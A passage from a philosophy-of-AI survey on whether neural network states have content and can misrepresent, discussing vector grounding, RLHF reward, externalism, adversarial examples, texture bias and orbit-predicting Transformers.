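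A state that can be wrong about text still has a satisfaction condition. A sceptic who welcomes this result because it limits the embeddings to text could therefore no longer say that training produces nothing with content.

### Escaping the dictionary

In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared the symbols in AI programs to the entries in a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, but the definition contains only more unfamiliar words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models face the same difficulty with vectors instead of symbols.

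In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and begins to answer them. It may use the signal for "coconut" in all the right places without connecting it with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if one castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Current language models often give plausible answers to such questions, but the original worry remains because those answers could still come from patterns in text.

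People use "grounding" for a word's links to sensory states, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that each of these links one representation to another, so none explains how any of them connects to the world. They call the missing connection referential grounding. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it:

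1. The state carries information about something in the world through suitable causal relations.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about. Our words can get their reference from other people without depending on those people to interpret what we say.

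The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate function it performs by doing so. Only an ultimate function could concern the world. They tentatively argue that pre-training sometimes supplies one, because there are far more ways to express facts than there are facts. For example, 200 countries and 50 ways of naming a capital make 10,000 sentences. A model could memorise them all, or it could store 200 country-capital pairs and 50 sentence patterns and combine them. The second method requires storing much less, so training favours it.

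Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose board state helped it predict legal moves. They acknowledge that games are a special case because the rules determine which moves are legal, and they expect pre-training on ordinary text to have the same effect only in limited domains. The argument also has a gap, because the 200 pairs could equally be pairs of names rather than pairs of countries and cities, and the saving would be the same.

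Giving a language model camera input would not settle whether its states concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what millions of people saw, heard and did. The model would learn to predict recordings, so we could still ask whether its states concerned anything beyond them. In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they are more hopeful about recent robot models that learn from images, language and movement together. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot act successfully.

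### When a match with the world counts

A model's internal states might also represent the world by structural correspondence, as the rat's hippocampus does on Shea's account. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines this proposal. Such a correspondence is a map $f$ from internal states to outside things that preserves a relation. For any two states $a$ and $b$,

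$$a\,R\,b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(a)\,S\,f(b)$$

The relation $R$ might be "has a higher activation than" and the relation $S$ might be "is north of". Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in language models' activation spaces that matched the order of events in time, and similar matches for places. Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between the activations that colour words produce and the similarities among the colours themselves.

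Such matches are easy to find. We can pair any four different activations with Canberra, Sydney, Brisbane and Darwin so that the activations rise from south to north. In Williams's example, distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog would not represent asteroids. A less far-fetched worry is that people's use of colour words already reflects the similarities among colours, so a model that matches the usage will match the colours as a side effect.

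Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match, which involves two things. First, later processing must respond to the internal relation. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of this in models that name capitals. Adding a particular vector in certain layers changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and the same vector changed "China" to "Beijing". However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

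Second, the match must help explain the system's success, and what counts as success depends on its task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

Williams follows Shea in choosing between the tasks by asking which outcomes training reinforced. Pre-training reinforced likely continuations. These are often true, but whether they were true did not affect any update of the weights. A model could still represent real capitals as a step towards its predictions. For instance, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a wrong one.

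Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model's states concern text or the world. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of which names occur together differs from the pattern of which cities are capitals. Researchers could adjust a layer to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means giving higher probabilities to the words people actually write.

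An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They pushed a model's activations towards or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But they tested models that had only been pre-trained, and scored the answers by whether they were true. They also did not compare the map of places with the patterns among words.

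The proposed experiment is limited because a more specific pattern in text matches the real capitals almost perfectly. Even if "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, "Canberra" is surely the more common word after "the capital of Australia is". An intervention could therefore hardly improve the fit to this pattern without improving the fit to the real capitals, or the reverse. When the two differ, as they would after the move to Kraków, a model with only pre-training succeeds to the extent that it matches the text.

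### What feedback rewards

Most chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. The raters are usually told to prefer honest answers as well as helpful and harmless ones.

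Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives models the ultimate function of producing true statements. Raters prefer "Canberra" because it is Australia's capital, so the states that lead to this answer survive further training because they carry information about Australia. Williams agrees that, unlike in pre-training, the truth of the answers now helps to explain the model's dispositions. As with the beaver's slap, having this function doesn't require performing it reliably, so a model that fabricates some answers can still have states about the world.

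*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether models need referential grounding to be as successful as they are. If patterns in text are enough to explain why a model answers "Canberra", a connection to the city adds nothing to the explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that further training changes what counts as success. A model that repeats a popular mistake succeeds at predicting text but fails at answering truthfully.

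Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason to agree is that the reward depends on the raters' approval and not directly on the truth. A common form of reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts the raters' choice by

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

If 70% of raters wrongly prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", the best-fitting scores put "Sydney" ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Nothing in this calculation refers to Australia, and training on the scores makes the model more likely to answer "Sydney".

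Shea's theory strengthens this objection. On that theory, the grass unit represented cows because its correlation with cows explained the low loss most directly. In feedback training, approval explains the reward directly, whereas truth explains it only if we add that raters usually approve of true answers. The cow classifier's training set also had 50 photographs in which the background did not match the animal and the label followed the animal. By contrast, feedback training never rewards a true answer over a false one that the raters prefer.

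The best reply is that approval has causes too. If raters look up the capital before choosing, then the fact that Canberra is the capital explains their approval and so explains the reward. This is persuasive for questions that raters can and do check. When they have to go by how confident or fluent an answer sounds, truth plays little part in what training reinforces. So the same training could give some of a model's states the function of tracking facts and others the function of tracking what people like to hear. (Even the second function would concern something outside text, since people's approval is not a pattern of words.)

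In verified feedback, a program checks each answer instead of raters, for instance by comparing it with the correct result of a calculation or by running the model's code on a set of tests. If the model answers 391 for 17 × 23, it gets the reward whatever anyone thinks of the answer. This makes verified feedback a better source of functions that depend on facts, but the reward still covers only what the program checks. Code that passes every test may do the wrong thing in other cases. If the question were the capital of Australia, the program would probably compare the answer with one that somebody had stored, and if the stored answer were "Sydney", training would reinforce "Sydney".

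A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raises a broader objection. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a set speed, until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. It is unclear why a language model should have content if such a controller does not. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that a controller tuned by feedback has very simple content, but then having content is much less remarkable than it seems in the debate about language models.

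### Words borrowed from a community

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start with what a program's output means rather than with the content of its internal states. They imagine that a program called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is, and she asks what makes it mean that. A diagram of the network, with its about 150,000 connections, doesn't answer her question. With different training data, the same program might have learned to guess people's favourite films.

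Cappelen and Dever answer that a system's content depends on its history and surroundings. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or state means depends partly on facts outside its user. The best-known example is Saul Kripke's account of names, in which somebody first gives a city the name "Canberra" and others pick it up from earlier users. A child who knows only the name can still refer to the city, even if she thinks it is in New Zealand.

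Kripke's account assumes that people intend to use a name for the same thing as those from whom they learned it. Cappelen and Dever think that assumptions like this tie existing externalist theories too closely to human beings. They propose to keep the theories' general structure and drop the features peculiar to people. On their approach, "Canberra" in a language model's output would refer to the city because the model acquired the word from a community that uses it for the city. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would then be true or false in the ordinary way, even if the model has only been pre-trained.

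*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects this conclusion. It argues that many expressions have several possible interpretations, such as "Canberra", which can mean the city or the Australian government. It holds that a speaker's intentions determine which interpretation is correct, and that language models have no such intentions. Externalists can reply that the surrounding words often determine the interpretation, as they do in "Canberra is the capital of Australia". That reply works less well for a sentence such as "Canberra has changed", where we would normally ask the speaker which meaning they intended.

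Externalists also have to explain why a model uses the word "Canberra" when a printing press only reproduces it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), Cappelen and Dever have argued elsewhere that the impression of talking to a linguistic agent soon disappears with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a consistent performance would not show the impression is justified. A better reason to distinguish a model from a press is that the model produces new sentences and its training shaped when it uses each word.

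Even if externalism correctly explains what a model's output means, it may explain little about the model's internal states. Lucie also points to a number, 13,483, that one neuron in the middle of SmartCredit produces, and asks what it means about her. Knowing what the output "550" means does not answer that question. Similarly, a sceptic can accept that a language model's sentences have their usual English meanings but deny that its hidden states mean anything.

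### If the capital moved without anyone writing about it

Suppose that Australia moves its capital to Sydney, but no text mentions the move and no rater has heard of it. A model still writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The views disagree about whether anything has gone wrong:

| View | What has the condition | Correctness condition | After the unreported move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory on embeddings | The embedding of each word | The word appears in the contexts that the embedding describes | Still correct |
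| Williams, pre-training only | The output, as a prediction | "Canberra" is a likely word in this position | Still correct |
| Williams, after human feedback | The output, and any internal match that the model exploits to produce it | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Incorrect |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after training for accuracy | States selected for carrying information about capitals | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Incorrect |
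| The approval objection | States selected for earning approval | Raters would approve of the answer | Still correct |
| Externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* | The sentence | The city that people call "Canberra" is the capital of the country they call "Australia" | Incorrect |

All these conditions were met before the move, so the model's ordinary successes don't show which of them belongs to its states. The correct condition may not be in the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give a model contents that match no human concept. For example, a state might track the city a country's official announcements come from. That city is usually the capital, but if a country's government sits elsewhere, the state would pick out a different city, and we would be wrong to call that a mistake about capitals.

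## Mistakes of image classifiers

In most countries, the capital is also where the government makes its announcements, so it is hard to tell which of the two a state tracks. Such features are easier to separate in image classifiers, because researchers can change one feature of a picture and keep the rest the same. When a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon", it may have misrepresented the panda, or it may have responded correctly to something in the picture that people ignore.

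### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Landgrebe and Smith use one in their argument, a flagpole that a network took for a Labrador. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, recount the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. After a change that people can hardly see, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99% probability.

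Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for such a picture as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $d$ the distance between them and $y'$ the wrong label. Gradient descent, which changes the weights during training, can also help with this search by changing the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

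Researchers usually tailor an adversarial change to one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change the labels of nearly all pictures. They computed it from 10,000 training photographs and let it change each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 255. When they added such a pattern to 50,000 other photographs, it changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they tested. The pattern for one network also changed more than half of the labels from each of the others. Further training on altered pictures lowered the rate for one network only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

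These ten-year-old results still raise the question of what went wrong inside the networks. A sceptic about content expects such failures, because if a network's states only covary with features of pictures, adding the right features will produce the state that normally goes with gibbons, whether or not there is a gibbon. Shea and Millikan can say that this state misrepresented the panda, because its function is to respond to gibbons. On Neander's account, the state's function may only be to respond to certain patterns of pixels, in which case it was correct. Someone who derives content from use expects the later layers to treat the altered panda as they treat gibbons, and can check this with an intervention. All of these views can explain the wrong label, but none predicts how small the change can be, so the result doesn't favour any of them.

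### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these mistakes are responses to real patterns in photographs. They treat a feature $f$ as a number computed from a picture, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

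$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pictures. In the cow example, the grass cue agrees with the animal in 950 photographs and disagrees in 50, so $\rho$ is 0.90. The same photographs could also contain a faint chessboard pattern. In most pictures of cows, the black squares would be one step brighter than otherwise and the white squares one step darker, and the reverse would hold in most pictures of camels. If this cue also agrees with the animal in 950 photographs, its $\rho$ is 0.90 too.

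An adversary who may change each pixel by two steps can't turn a pasture into a desert, so $\gamma$ for the grass cue remains 0.90. But two steps are enough to reverse the chessboard without anyone seeing the difference. The reversal lowers the average for that cue by 2 and makes its $\gamma$ equal to $-1.10$. Ordinary training doesn't favor the grass cue, because the loss depends on how useful a cue is and not on whether people can see it.

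Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns:

1. They trained a network on photographs with the correct labels.
2. They altered each photograph slightly to make this network give it a label that they had chosen.
3. They replaced the photograph's correct label with the chosen one, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

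In one version they chose the labels at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The results for CIFAR10 and a restricted version of ImageNet were:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

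Random guessing would classify 10% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that relied on visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost every image wrong. The correct answers must therefore come from patterns that people don't notice. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly lacked such patterns, and ordinary training on it produced networks much harder to fool.

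The altered pictures got their patterns from a network trained on the correct labels. In a 2020 article on adversarial examples, Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the experiment therefore only passed information from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only the faint patterns could have carried the information. This is a good reply, since everything visible in the fixed-rule pictures matched the wrong label. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit other researchers' follow-up experiments with refining the account, for instance by making some of the patterns visible.

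The account does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit useful patterns, and a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs". It also repeats the experiment of training a network on pictures that look mislabelled, and again finds that the network classifies normal pictures accurately. So some of these mistakes may be correct responses to something people ignore, but others probably are not.

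### One label, two verdicts

Theories of content also have different implications for the fixed-rule experiment. If the rule labelled every dog "cat", all the new network's training pictures with that label showed dogs carrying the faint patterns of cats. On Shea's theory, a state represents the thing whose correlation with it most directly explains success in training. That was cats for the original network, but it cannot have been cats for the new one, so the faint pattern is a better candidate. If both networks label an altered dog "cat", the original network has misrepresented the dog, while the new one has responded correctly to the pattern.

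The new network acquired its own weights from different feedback, whereas a downloaded copy has the same weights as the original for the same reasons. This difference counts against a reply that a defender of Shea might give, that the new network inherits its content from the original as a copy does.

Someone who looks only at how later layers process the pattern would give the two states the same content if they had the same effects. A sceptic will add that the new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly without training on a correctly labelled one, so accuracy is a poor sign that a network's states are about animals. The theories have different implications for the two networks, but the experiment doesn't show which theory is right, because all of them are consistent with the measured accuracies.

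### Cats with elephant skin

Unlike the altered panda, some test pictures have no plainly correct label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture.) The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories and had four networks and a group of people classify them. The people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds.

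Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network called ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time after ordinary training and 81% of the time after training on the repainted pictures.

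The instructions told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so it is odd to cite the networks' answers as errors when "elephant" is a fair description of part of the picture. The networks' training doesn't settle whether the answers are errors either, because elephants and elephant skin almost always appeared together. Shea's theory would probably give the network's state the content "elephant", and Neander's would give it something like "elephant skin". A sceptic can say that the answer depends on which correlate is stronger, and a use theorist can say that it shows which feature the network relies on. All four views also predict that the answers would change after the repainting.

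The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and later work questions what the test measured. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) covered the backgrounds of the test pictures in white and gradually restored them. ResNet-50 chose the texture more often as more of the background returned. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the textures contained small pieces of shape, and point out that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

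Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small shapes. With the six-by-six grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%.

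This test shows that researchers can be wrong about which feature a network responds to. Anyone who says a network responded correctly to a feature people ignore has to identify that feature, and "texture" may have been the wrong name for it. Because the test was different, it does not show how newer networks would label the cat with elephant skin, and the strongest vision models of 2026 may behave differently again.

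### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in other conditions, such as grass in pictures of cows. A network can classify many images correctly by relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested the same design on the repainted pictures, the figure fell to 10.0%.

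*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) uses the established name "Clever Hans Problem" for networks' reliance on subtle features of this kind. Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but was watching his questioners' posture and unintended movements. His admirers were wrong about what he was responding to, but nobody concluded that he perceived nothing.

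Similarly, when we discover a shortcut, we learn more about which feature a state tracks than about whether the state has content. If a classifier relies on grass, we can predict that it will miss a cow on a beach and report one in an empty pasture. Neander and Shea would still disagree about whether the grass unit means "grass" or "cow". But the shortcut doesn't support the claim that the unit means nothing, since Hutto and Myin would deny content even to a perfectly reliable cow detector.

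The shortcut suggests that if the unit has content, and content follows what a state responds to, then the content is closer to "grass" than to "cow". This does not prove that the unit represents grass. To do so, it would have to be capable of being wrong about grass. It seems to be wrong when a green carpet makes it fire, but someone could reply that the unit means "grass or green carpet", which is the disjunction problem again.

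Boge also worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds on new data by using features that people cannot recognise. The content of its states might then have no name. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz 2023) gives a simple example of how we could miss this. Researchers may find that a unit responds to the parts of pictures that show planes and call it a plane detector. The unit may instead be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and it would respond to the same parts of the pictures either way.

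### Artefacts such as lens flare

Buckner suggests that some adversarial responses may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that an instrument produces as it interacts with the world. Such patterns are not noise, but they do not belong to the photographed scene either. For example, a bright light can scatter inside a camera and leave coloured discs on the photograph. This lens flare carries information about where the light was, but someone who took a disc for an object in the sky would be mistaken.

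His most exact example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.09 beside the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot helps show when the jump happened but misstates the signal's value. In a heart recording, it could help time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes.

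This is a helpful model for a network's errors, because the same state can carry useful information and still cause errors in later layers, depending on how they use it. But Buckner admits that artefacts are hard to define. If an artefact is an unwanted pattern, what counts as one depends on people's purposes, as the sceptic holds for errors in general. If it is any pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, its presence does not imply that anything is wrong.

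People's failure to see a pattern doesn't make it an artefact either. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in one another's feathers that are invisible to us. To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends analysing the same data with networks of different designs, since a pattern that appears in only one design is more likely to be an artefact. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by such pictures when trained normally. This suggests that the patterns aren't specific to a single network, although different designs could share an artefact, just as different cameras produce lens flare.

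### Explanations that nobody can read

Solving the optimisation problem behind adversarial examples can also help explain a program's decisions. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000. A search for the smallest change that reverses the decision might find that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such "counterfactual explanations" for people affected by automated decisions. Browne and Swift ask why the same calculation produces a useful explanation for the loan and a baffling one for the panda.

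Wachter and colleagues thought that the usual adversarial methods make tiny changes to too many pixels and produce unrealistic pictures. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel often fools a network, and that some altered pictures still fool it after someone prints and photographs them. They think the difference between a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example is whether the changed feature means something to people. An applicant understands what her income is, but the redness of one pixel means almost nothing to anyone. If we knew what the hidden units meant, we could say that the network would have classified a picture as a "car" if the unit for hubcaps had been more active.

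This explains why adversarial examples are poor explanations, but it leaves open whether the network misrepresented anything. Browne and Swift say that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers. On that definition, a unit that fires at an altered picture without whiskers has only become a slightly less reliable correlate. The definition doesn't make that firing false. The clear meaning of "income" in the bank's data doesn't settle the question either, because people gave the number that meaning.

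### Strange errors and human illusions

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the correct answer would find it wildly wrong. Such errors don't have to be produced on purpose, since the unaltered photographs in a collection called ImageNet-A also cause them.

They explain these errors by differences in how people and networks rank the possible answers. If someone fails to recognise an elephant, we expect a guess such as "hippopotamus". A network's next most probable label may be one that people would never consider. This affects how far we should trust the network. Suppose a medical program judges 990 of 1,000 cases correctly and an oncologist judges 950 correctly. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the program's judgement is not automatically better justified, because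 its ten mistakes may be of a kind that no doctor would make.

They borrow a thought experiment from Paul Humphreys, in which a man named Roger is almost always right about pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. This would make us doubt that his beliefs about cubes are justified, but it would not show that he has none. If he made the same mistake with every cube of a certain size, we might start to wonder what he means by "hippopotamus", but that is a doubt about which content his judgement has, not about whether it has any. Both conditions for strange error also describe how an error strikes people, so strangeness alone is weak evidence about what happens inside a network.

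People and networks may differ less than they seem to. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial pictures and asked them to guess which label a computer had given. The participants guessed correctly far more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what a picture looks like much as people do, but that nobody trained them to distinguish this from what the picture seems to show. People make this distinction when they notice that a cloud looks like a dog but don't think it is one.

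The distinction between looking like a dog and being taken for one matters for misrepresentation. Someone who says that a cloud looks like a dog has made no mistake, but someone who believes that the cloud is a dog has. A classifier outputs "dog" in both cases, so a sceptic could argue that it never takes anything to be a dog. A function theorist can answer that training rewarded the label for pictures of dogs and not for pictures of clouds, so the label is wrong for the cloud even if the network has no separate state for appearances.

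### When an error is the network's own

On Shea's theory, an error can belong to a network because its training history sets the standard, even if the labels came from people. A stricter standard would require something in the network to treat the answer as wrong. The picture of a cat with elephant skin suggests a way to test this. Burgert and colleagues cite studies which found that the deeper layers of networks contain shape information that the networks do not consistently use to classify images. So the picture may produce a state that covaries with cat shapes even though the network classifies it as an elephant.

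Suppose that another part of the network compared that state with the answer and, when they disagreed, made the network process the picture again and revise its answer. Researchers could fix the weights, withhold the labels and see whether the network revises its answers. They could also disable the comparison to check that it causes the revisions. An ordinary classifier produces its answer in a single pass, so it can't revise it in this way. A person can similarly correct their judgement of the Müller-Lyer illusion by measuring the lines.

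A revision would still have to count as a correction and not just a change. As with the grass unit and the shape detector, "cat outline" and "elephant skin" conflict only if the network uses both as evidence about which animal the picture shows. If it does, and if its revisions reliably make its answers about new photographs more accurate, we would have good reason to call its earlier answer a mistake by its own standard.

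## Mistakes of language and sequence models

An image classifier gives each picture one label, so there is little else to compare a wrong label with. But a language model can answer many questions about the same thing, and its other answers can help us decide whether to call an internal state false. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when they should have five, seven and five. This one false belief explains why all the haikus the person writes are wrong in the same way, and why we can expect the person to reject correct ones too.

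A sceptic about content will say only that the state behind a model's mistake was active outside its usual conditions. Calling the state false explains more than that if it also lets us predict what else the model will get wrong.

### Orbits without a law of force

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained this with a law that gives the force between the sun and a planet from their masses and the distance between them:

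$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The Transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.

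They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. A network that already works with masses and distances should learn this from few examples, but the forces it gave were poor. Vafa and colleagues took five samples of solar systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each sample, including these two:

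$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\Big(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In the first formula, distance makes no difference at all.

The formulas don't show that the network contains five wrong laws, because the program returns a formula even when the numbers follow no law. But the task was feasible, since the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of a simple method that Vafa and colleagues also tried. This method had the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the most similar known cases.

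The network saw only positions, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so this comparison may seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the program again found a senseless formula.

In a much smaller test, they gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and a few of the forces, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had no further training, so this is weak evidence about them and even weaker evidence about later models.

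Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered the order of the intervals. A network is unlikely to compute a force that depends on distance if it can't compute how far apart two points are.

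They trained new Transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs, which kept small errors from building up. What a linear probe could then read from the activations depended on how many positions the network could use for each prediction. Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the best probe accounted for:

| Positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
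|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the same kind of network can come to resemble Newton's model or Kepler's, and the one that resembled Kepler's made better predictions. This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues, because the evidence comes from probes alone and the problem was easier. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

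The sceptic can say that the first network did what its training rewarded. It found regularities that were good enough to predict positions, and none of its states was about force. That is a reason to deny that its states had content about force, but they may have had some other content.

A realist needn't call any state in that network false either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that a model's activations have truth conditions, and distinguishes these temporary states from the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A law of force would be in the weights, because it would govern how the network gets from one position to the next. The law could therefore be missing without any activation misrepresenting anything.

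A state that carries information about the size of an ellipse is a better candidate for a false representation. Suppose noisy positions push this state to 1.2 when half the ellipse's long axis, $a$, is really 1.0. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet takes $2\pi a^{1.5}$ to complete an orbit. If the later layers rely on the state, the network should behave as if the orbit took 8.3 units of time instead of 6.3, or about 41 steps instead of 31, and the predicted planet will fall further and further behind the real one. We can predict the direction and size of these errors from the claim that the state represents the orbit as too large, but not from the claim that the state was active outside its usual conditions.

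The sceptic can make the same prediction by adding that the state had the value it usually has for orbits of size 1.2. But in these data the size of an orbit fixes its period, so the state also usually has that value for orbits with a period of 8.3 time units. The realist faces the same choice between size and period, so calling the state false does not settle which of them it is false about.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. In those cases, the state behind the output is false if it means "the board looks like this" but true if it means "these moves are legal". The earlier edits to Othello-GPT's board state don't settle which it means, because they changed the legal moves along with the board.

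The networks also had more trouble telling two boards apart when the same moves were legal on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a Transformer scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. However, its training on moves helped with other questions about the board. It learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design starting from random weights. A network whose states concerned only legal moves would probably not have gained so much.

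### Correct definitions and failed applications

Mancoridis and colleagues compared how language models define concepts with how they use them. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had the models classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

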